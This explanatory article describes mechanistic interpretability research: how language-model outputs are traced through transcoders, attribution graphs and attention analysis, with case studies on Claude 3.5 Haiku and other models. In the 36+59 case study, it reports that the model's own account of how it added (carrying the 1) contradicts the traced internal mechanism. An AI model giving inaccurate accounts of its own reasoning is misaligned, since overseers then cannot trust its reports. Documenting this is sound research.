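# Can the outputs of large neural networks be fully explained?

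## What a full explanation of one output would contain

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through long chains of multiplication and addition. Programmers design the layout of the chain, and a training procedure sets the constants in it, called weights or parameters, by repeatedly adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights, and nobody can inspect them and explain in ordinary words why a particular prompt led to a particular reply. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out such explanations from a network's internal operations. Researchers disagree on how complete the explanations can become and how much work a complete one would take.

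### From a prompt to the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, and each new token comes from one run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass. One example is Meta's Llama 3 70B continuing the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". The model has 70 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives its dimensions.

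The network begins by replacing each token with a vector, here a list of 8,192 numbers. The vectors then go through 80 layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. At "from", it computes how heavily to weigh each earlier token and mixes in information from the earlier vectors in proportion, so that information about "dog" and "stop" can reach the end of the sentence. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by tables of weights to get 28,672 intermediate values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies again to get back to 8,192 numbers. Each intermediate unit is a neuron. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons as layers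 times MLP width, which gives about 2.3 million for a model of this shape.

Both parts of a layer add their results to a running vector. After layer 80, the network compares the vector at the last position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. Software outside the network then picks a token, sometimes by taking the most likely one and sometimes by a weighted random draw. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also separates the model, which returns probabilities, from the system around it. When the software draws at random, an account of the network can explain the probabilities but not which token was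 drawn.

### The account that always exists

A computer can record every number in a forward pass, so in one sense a full explanation of an output is always available. The list of every operation, in order, leaves no part of what produced the output unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this list the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network returns this output for this input.

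*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the same count. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Someone reading one operation a second without stopping would need about 4,400 years to read the list of operations for a single token position. The last position draws on what the network computed at the earlier ones, so the whole list for a hundred-token prompt would take about a hundred times as long.

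The rule of thumb underestimates the length of the list because it ignores the comparisons that attention makes between positions. The computation for these comparisons grows with the length of the text, but by the textbook's formula it equals the rest only at around 64,000 tokens for a model this wide. The rule overestimates the length for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, but even a list a tenth as long would take centuries.

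Even a reader who got to the end of the full list of calculations would struggle to understand the output. The list would contain billions of entries like "0.013 × −1.8 = −0.0234, add to the total", with no reference to a dog. The reader couldn't tell the steps that determined the output from those that give similar results for almost any prompt. If someone changed "dog" to "baby", the reader would have to start again. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording observed that even with a complete description of a trained network, nobody they knew felt that they understood how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's terms to describe what is missing. Researchers know essentially everything at the level of implementation, where the matrix multiplications happen. They don't know the algorithm, the level above, which consists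 of the quantities the network represents and what it does with them.

### Why this token rather than that one

"Why did the network output this?" is an incomplete question unless it specifies an alternative output. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in philosophy and the social sciences, illustrates this with the example of Elizabeth opening a door. We could ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael. The event is the same in each case, but the answers have little in common. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. He argued that contrastive explanations are generally easier to derive than complete ones, and that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that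 the differences stand out.

The dog prompt comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), which brought the idea to language models. GPT-2 continues the sentence with "barking". Without a foil, a standard method that scores each input word for its influence gives most of the credit to "from", the word just before "barking". This is true but not very useful, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", and "crying" or "walking" would also fit. With "crying" as the foil, the method picks out "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it picks out "stop", since people more often want barking stopped than walking. Yin and Neubig then showed volunteers an input, two candidate tokens and an explanation, and asked which token the model had more likely produced. Contrastive explanations made their guesses significantly more accurate.

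The contrast also has an exact numerical form. The ratio of the probabilities of tokens A and B is *e* raised to the difference of their logits, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels. So "why A rather than B" becomes "what made logit A exceed logit B by this much". Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, write it as

Δℓ = ℓ(A) − ℓ(B) = h · (w(A) − w(B)),

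where h is the final vector and w(A) and w(B) are the stored vectors for the two tokens. A difference of 1 means that the model favours A by odds of about 2.7 to 1. Whatever raised both logits equally drops out, which removes much of the computation that has nothing to do with the choice. The researcher can then work backwards through the layers and divide Δℓ among the input words or the internal parts.

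A suitable foil is often hard to find. In wrong answers on standard benchmarks, Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token at which the model went wrong and an alternative token that would lead it back to a correct answer. They also required a logit difference above 1. They found pairs that met these criteria for 41 percent of failures on mathematics problems and 17 percent on long tasks for software agents. The criteria were deliberately strict, and looser ones would include more cases. Even so, many questions about a model concern a whole paragraph or plan, and it isn't obvious that one pair of tokens can represent that.

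### What a good answer has to do

An explanation can fit a network's output and still be wrong about how the network produced it. For example, two programs can sort lists by different methods, so a description of one would be wrong about the other even if they gave the same result on every list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes a case in which two research groups studied networks on the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

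Completeness is how much of the cause an explanation covers. Suppose the logit of "barking" exceeds that of "crying" by 4, and the parts named in the explanation contribute 3 of the 4. The explanation is 75 percent complete by that measure, though another measure could give a different figure. Percentages can also miss some kinds of gaps. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies find a component that affects the behaviour but don't say what operation it performs. They think a complete account covers what the system computes and why, how it does so, and which parts carry out each step. They cite work on factual recall in which researchers located the layers that carry a fact, then found that intervening there did not reliably edit the fact.

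Brevity is another criterion, and it conflicts with completeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several ways to measure it: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Length in bits also depends on what the reader already knows, since a mathematician needs only the words "Fourier transform" where someone else needs a chapter. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as what the field should try to reduce, with measures of faithfulness and complexity as practical proxies. But compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the document inside it and no easier to understand.

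Prediction is the requirement that most separates explanation from record-keeping. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. An account fitted to one prompt may predict behaviour on other prompts badly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build for each prompt a rewritten version of the network that matches the original exactly on that prompt. They compare it to the local approximation of a curve at a point, which is close to the curve nearby and less accurate further away. Because the rewritten version is built to match, the match is not evidence that it works in the same way as the original. Testing that requires changing something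 and checking the result.

The operation list is perfectly faithful and complete, but it fails the other two standards. Most published explanations meet those two but fall short on faithfulness and completeness. The right balance depends on what the explanation is for. A guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than a rough idea of which word in the prompt caused an error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim, "Dmitry's Koan", according to which nobody interprets a network outright, only at some chosen scale of precision.

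### Neurons, features and circuits

A shorter account needs bigger units than single operations. The example has only 2.3 million neurons, but most of them would make poor units because a single neuron often becomes active for several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. A label such as "the dog neuron" would then be wrong on much of the text where the neuron is active. Early work on image networks did find some neurons that seemed to stand for recognisable things. Sharkey and colleagues report polysemanticity in attention heads too. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer.

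The usual explanation for polysemanticity, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, provided that only a few are present at a time. For example, two neurons can represent the three concepts "dog", "Texas" and "past tense". If the neurons' values are the horizontal and vertical axes of a graph, each concept can be an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. When only "dog" is present, the neurons' activity matches the "dog" arrow. Projecting that activity onto each arrow gives 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative values to zero removes the false readings. Each neuron changes its value for at least two concepts, so neither represents just one. When two concepts appear together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If this rarely happens, the network gains more from representing the extra concept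 than it loses from these errors.

If this is right, the parts to look for are directions like the arrows. Most researchers use the word "features" for directions or units in the network's activity that stand for something describable. To find them, researchers usually train a second, wider network to rebuild the first network's activity from a small number of active units, then try to label each unit by looking at the text that activates it. A circuit is a set of features or other parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that a circuit should be minimal, and theorists have since defined minimality exactly. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw the features and their influences on one another as an attribution graph.

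None of this is settled theory. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), the field rests on the assumptions that some algorithm simpler than the full network explains the behaviour and that a small subset of the network runs it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise treats features, circuits and readable algorithms as working assumptions, and calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science". Sharkey and colleagues, who include many of the developers of these methods, concede that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that superposition may be more a useful way of talking than a fact about networks.

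### Finding, writing down and using an explanation

The claim that a network is harder to explain than to run can refer to the work of finding the explanation, the length of the explanation, or the work of using it, for instance to predict what the network will do with a new prompt. One of these can be large while the others are small. For example, the two prime factors of a very large number may take months of computing to find, but they fit on a few lines, and multiplying them to check takes almost no time.

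The operation list takes little extra work to find, since the computer only has to save what it already computes, but it is extremely long and doesn't make it any easier to work out the output for a changed prompt. A table of every possible prompt with its output would be quick to consult but far too large to write. Among current methods, Ameisen and colleagues note that training their feature-finding network can take significant resources and effort up front, but the same network can then be used for later prompts. Even after they remove the less influential parts, a graph for a single prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a good explanation may take a lot of resources to find, but they want its length to grow more slowly than the number of parameters and not to depend on the number of possible inputs.

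### Whether there is a short explanation to find

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that hope. The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network fits in under a hundred lines, which people in the field understand well, but the trained network's knowledge is in its millions of weights. In their comparison of tic-tac-toe and Go, three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. People have tried for centuries to explain good Go play in books, with limited success, and Lillicrap and Kording suppose that any small set of rules would leave out much of what a strong player needs.

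Recognising objects or using language, they argue, resembles Go more than tic-tac-toe, because the world is full of facts that can't be derived from other facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. A network that performs well has to store such facts, so any description of the network that performs equally well has to contain them too. On the evidence available in 2019, networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs did not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no more readable than the originals. They also argue that a network can't be summarised in the way that temperature and pressure summarise a gas of countless atoms, because the parts of a brain, and by analogy those of a trained network, are not interchangeable as atoms of a gas are.

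They advised understanding the architecture, the training objective and the learning rule instead. That description is short, but it doesn't explain the output "barking", because deriving one output from it would require collecting the data and training the network again. Tracing an output back to the training data that made it likely also answers a different question, and Vilas and colleagues distinguish such work from the study of inner mechanisms.

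The usual reply is that a network that only stored particular cases would fail on anything new. Large networks do well on text and images that were not in their training data. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a basic hypothesis of deep learning is that this ability comes from shared computation, in which the same machinery handles many inputs. That machinery needs to be described only once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks generalise to the extent that they learn regularities in the world, and that these regularities make a short description possible. They add that networks trained on randomised data may memorise without ever generalising. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) considers the view that architecture, objective and learning rule are a sufficient description, and suggests that more compact descriptions of the trained network still seem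 possible, since only certain sets of weights perform well. A stronger claim, the universality hypothesis, is that similar features and circuits recur across tasks and models. *Unboxing the Black Box* says that this, if true, might allow researchers to apply knowledge of small models to large ones.

Shared machinery can shorten the description of how a network retrieves facts, but it does not reduce the number of facts. A global explanation, one that covers every possible input, would therefore presumably consist of a manageable set of mechanisms and an enormous table of facts. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that somebody may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand what generalising networks have learned, but offer no argument for it.

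Much of the argument doesn't apply to a local explanation, which covers one input or a fixed set of inputs. What the network has stored about balloons, for example, has little to do with why it wrote "barking" rather than "crying". Ameisen and colleagues find on the order of a hundred features active at each token position, from dictionaries that hold up to 30 million. A description of what happened on one prompt can therefore be far shorter than a description of the network. But each feature is only as informative as its label, and someone must first train the dictionary and work out what its features mean.

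## Case studies that trace single outputs of large language models

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers tracing individual outputs of language models. Ameisen and colleagues described the method, mostly using a small 18-layer research model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, with features as its nodes and their influences on one another as its edges. By the papers' standard, an explanation is complete if all the influence on the chosen token runs through features and none comes from a remainder that the features fail to capture. An explanation can meet this standard without explaining why each attention head gave each earlier token the weight it did, which on some prompts is most of what needs explaining.

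### A readable substitute for the MLPs

The method begins by training a second network whose units are easier to label than neurons. There are two main designs. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity at one point from a few active features. This gives a list of what the model represents at that point, but not how it got from one list to the next. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features stand in for the computation itself. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the equation for a single layer:

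MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the vector that enters the layer. Each f is the activation of one feature, and most of these activations are zero on any given token. Each d is the vector that the feature adds to the output when it is active, and b is a constant.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the running vector at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its two equations are

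a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The encoder multiplies the running vector x at layer ℓ by a table of weights E to get one number per feature. The JumpReLU function then keeps the numbers that exceed a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The decoder estimates the output of the MLP at layer ℓ by adding up the contributions of the active features at that layer and every earlier layer, each through its own table of weights D.

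Training adjusts E and D to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ), summed over layers and features

The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the MLP's real output y. On its own, it would favor activating so many features at once that nobody could interpret the result. The sparsity loss discourages this. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at 1, so the penalty is roughly a count of active features. The formula multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors, ‖Dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without activating fewer features, by shrinking the activations and enlarging the vectors. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and c sets how quickly tanh levels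 off.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an ordinary transcoder for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may be wrong about the mechanism. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this, the shorter graph omits it.

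Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute by running the 18-layer model with the transcoder's estimate in place of every MLP output. The most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. The figure would probably be higher for ordinary text, because they excluded trivial cases by selecting prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. The test is severe because each layer receives the errors of earlier layers and adds its own.

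### From the substitute to a graph

A substitute that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts can't explain the original's outputs by itself, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate, and add the gap back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning the proportions in which each head mixes information from earlier tokens, at their values from that run, along with the divisors that keep the model's vectors at a steady scale. The result, called the local replacement model, matches the original on that prompt by construction.

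With these quantities frozen, nothing happens between one feature's output and the next feature's threshold except addition and multiplication by constants. It is therefore possible to divide a feature's input exactly among its sources. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, which measures how far the vectors that s adds to the model point in the direction that t reads. It sums over every route from s to t, including routes through attention heads that carry information to a later token. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If the whole input is 5, the other 3 must come from other nodes in the graph.

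Those other nodes can be features, tokens of the prompt or error nodes. An error node stands for the gap that the researchers added back at one layer and position. It has no label, and it has outgoing edges but no incoming ones because nobody knows what produced it. The graph ends at the logit of the output token. Computing the graph takes one backward pass for each target node, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses single-layer transcoders on the open Qwen-3 models, keeps only the 7,500 most influential features. A graph then takes seconds to compute for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

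The target can be any single number, not just a token's logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* builds the graph the same way but traces back from the score of a linear probe, a simple detector for whether a concept is present in the model's activity. Tracing back from the difference between two logits would make the graph a contrastive explanation. The graphs in the two Anthropic papers trace one token's logit, so they explain what raised the score of "Austin" but don't compare it with "Houston".

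### Pruning and scoring

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues drop the plus and minus signs from the edge weights and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Call the resulting table A. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths between nodes, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

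B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They then keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and the strongest edges until these account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and they report that it reduces the behaviour explained by only 20 percent.

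"Behaviour explained" here means a share of influence, which Ameisen and colleagues measure with two scores. Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node, and the feature gets 75 percent of its input from the prompt and 25 percent from another error node. The replacement score counts only unbroken paths from the prompt to the output, so it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In this example, it averages 80 percent with a weight of 1 and 75 percent with a weight of 0.8, which gives about 0.78.

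When the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The replacement score means that about two-fifths of the influence on "telephone", traced back to its source, came from error nodes. With single-layer transcoders, the replacement score fell to 0.37 while the completeness score barely changed, at 0.78, so a description such as "80 percent complete" is hard to interpret unless it names the score.

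Pruning lowers completeness further because the deleted nodes count as errors. For a prompt about the invented International Advanced Security Group, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70, and a stricter setting reduced them to 27 and 0.58. Neither score penalises the frozen attention patterns. The calculation also ignores signs, so a feature that suppressed the output counts as much as one that promoted it.

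### "DAG"

The main worked example for the 18-layer model is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with the single token "DAG". The organisation doesn't exist, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in a different mix of capitalisation and context. These differences don't matter here, because all three have positive edges to the same later features and only the word's first letter is relevant. The researchers therefore grouped them by hand into what they call a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough.

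The simplified graph has three main paths. "Digital" leads to features that promote a D in the first open place of the acronym, "Analytics" leads to a feature that promotes an A in the next place, and "Group" leads to features that promote a final G. The D and A paths feed into a "say DA_" feature group. That group and the G path feed into a "say DAG" feature group, which raises the logit of "DAG". Other features represent that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym has already begun with N. The word features also have direct edges to the output, which pass through attention heads but no further MLP.

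When the researchers reversed the sign of the activations for one word, the features for that word's first letter weakened, as the graph implied. Reversing the "say _A" group had little effect on the output until they made the change five times as strong. This was partly because that group has only one feature, while the group for D has six.

A reader could use this explanation to predict that replacing "Analytics" with "Biology" should give "DBG". But "National" has very little influence on the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mattered mainly by affecting where the attention heads got their information, which the method does not trace. The graph shows that the "D" came from "Digital", but not how the model selected the right word for each place.

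### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, as a person would. Or Dallas and Austin might have appeared together so often in its training data that it needs no middle step.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a path through Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin in the graph. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" separately activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital groups together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". Other positive edges run directly from Dallas features to Austin features.

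To check the Texas step, the researchers built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same layout, with California features in the middle and "Sacramento" at the end. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the replacement features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit the mechanism less well. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give words that aren't capitals.

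This is about as good as current explanations of a single output get. It clearly explains why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and the swap confirms that explanation in the original model. It is less clear how much of the result came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because the swap shows only that the Texas features were enough to change the answer. The labels are also rough. One of the "Texas" features responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas, which doesn't matter for this prompt but could for another. Near the end of the network, another feature makes "Austin" less likely just when it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues have often seen such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

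### 36 + 59

For addition, the researchers could check each feature on every relevant input, the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one for numbers that end in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=" by using two sets of paths at the same time. One set approximates the sum by combining "about 36" with "about 60", which activates features for a sum near 92. The other set handles only the last digits. In it, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums that end in 5. Together, the two sets lead to 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

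The model needs the middle step, where features for combinations such as "6 and 9" work like entries in an addition table, because each feature only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers, so that it was active for 1+4 and for 2+3. The combined input for these two cases equals the combined input for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs of cases contain the same four numbers. If 1+4 and 2+3 are both above the threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must be as well, and the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

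When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The answer stayed about the same size, but its last digit became that of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, from 6+6, but the model answered 91. The explanation is roughly right but not exact enough to predict every such change.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the "95" in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before and no carrying step among the paths they identified. In this one example, the internal trace contradicts the model's explanation. They interpret this to mean that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. It learned to describe carrying the 1 from the many descriptions in text written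 by people, while its method of adding came from whatever adjustments to the weights gave correct sums.

The same addition features were also active in unexpected contexts, such as a list of academic references. There, the "6 and 9" feature was active where the model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and wrote 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model wrote 1998. A single description of this mechanism therefore applies to different kinds of text that need addition, but why the model starts adding in a bibliography remains unexplained.

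The researchers also mislabeled one of the addition features when they looked only at examples of ordinary text. They thought the "6 and 9" feature detected sums ending in 5, and corrected the label after checking the complete grid. No such grid exists for features like "harmful request" or "unknown name", and Ameisen and colleagues expect worse mistakes in labeling those.

### How often the method works

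The cases above are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. The estimate is their judgement rather than a measurement, and it does not indicate how much of each output they understood. They write that even in the successful cases, the published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

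Some traces fail because of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe Claude refusing a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, because the transcoder had seen little such text. The refusal features were visible, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them. This is a serious weakness, because unusual inputs are often the ones people most want explained.

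Graphs also leave out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity is sometimes what causes an output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits them. The team worked around this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the made-up Michael Batkin and collecting features that were active in either. This works when the researcher already has a suitable contrasting prompt in mind.

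Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" but found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders divided the contexts more finely. Grouping features by hand hides the problem within one graph but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

### Why information moved from one token to another

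On some prompts, a graph built with frozen attention patterns leaves out the most important part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it copied that word rather than "visiting" or "sad". Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't explain how the model identified 1945, the date beside that letter, as correct.

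In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover part of this. An attention head decides how much to take from an earlier token by computing a score from two vectors: one at the position that receives the information, called the query, and one at the earlier position, called the key. The score is

score = x(query)ᵀ W x(key)

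where W is a fixed table of weights for that head. If each vector is a sum of features, the score expands into a sum with one term for every pair of features, plus terms for constants and errors. With a hundred active features at each position, there are ten thousand pairs, which the researchers sort by size to find the few that matter.

They also needed to know which heads carried each edge. Information can pass between features many layers apart through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They solved this by training sparse autoencoders at every layer and tracing only from one layer to the next. Several heads in the same layer can still carry an edge in parallel, but no edge involves a chain of heads across layers. However, paths through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the new graphs may be more specific to their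 prompt than the old ones.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found two stages. When the model processes "Sally", certain heads attend to a title just before a first name and copy the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, and in particular to the name of an aunt or uncle. "Sally" fits both descriptions, so they copy it. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, which made up between 3 and 10 percent of all heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to alter that many because when one head stops attending to a word, heads in later layers tend to compensate.

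In the multiple-choice case, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. This explanation is better than the original, but it doesn't cover how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In the graph, that recognition comes partly from features for 1945 as the year the war ended.

The extension also has gaps. The proportions each head assigns to earlier tokens must add up to 1, so a head may take information from one token because its scores for the others were low. The method calculates scores for all positions but has no automatic way to pick out those low scores. Kamath and colleagues also set aside the effect of word order, which matters if, for example, a text mentions two aunts.

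A description of an attention head based on one prompt may not hold for other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku over a broad range of text and found that a head's general behaviour rarely matches what it appears to do in a narrow task. For example, the heads that pick the answer in multiple-choice questions use the same selection mechanism in many other kinds of text.

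Some researchers build readable substitutes for attention too. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces every attention and MLP component of GPT-2 with transcoders, including separate ones for queries and keys that have about 10 to 20 active features per token. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Kamath and colleagues reported that substitutes for attention layers in Claude built up so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

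### Tracing without a replacement model

All the methods described so far depend on a second network that may work differently from the original. Two methods from 2026 use only the numbers from a single forward pass of the original.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, call their method ACC++ and begin with the attention heads, which the 2025 graphs left unexplained. A standard operation in linear algebra splits a head's table of weights into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Each pair works like a channel on which earlier parts of the model can influence the head. ACC++ then takes four steps:

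1. Choose a head and the two tokens it connects.
2. Split the vector at each of the two tokens into the contributions of all earlier heads, MLPs and token embeddings.
3. Project each contribution onto each channel, which gives a long list of candidate signals.
4. Rank the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention to that token, and remove them from the top until the attention falls below a threshold.

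The signals removed in the last step form the explanation. The procedure starts with the heads that directly affect the output and repeats for each head it finds, until none are left. It accounts for competition between tokens because it uses the final proportions rather than the raw scores.

In the main test task, a sentence introduces two people, say Mary and John, and stops just as John is giving something to somebody. The correct next word is "Mary". On this task in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google, the average graph had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for the previous version of the method. Franco and colleagues then had one language model write a short description of each signal and a second model judge whether it fitted. By their statistical test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in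 Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test is easy to pass because it checks only whether a description fits the signal's strongest examples better than random text.

They also traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. In their account, an MLP in layer 17 adds a signal to the final word "is" that directs a head in layer 18 toward geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence, where later components reinforce it. They mention no separate Texas step. This doesn't contradict the result for Claude, which is a different and more capable model. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output, so it could miss a step from Dallas to Texas inside the MLPs. The 2025 graphs explain the MLPs and take attention as given, while ACC++ does nearly the reverse.

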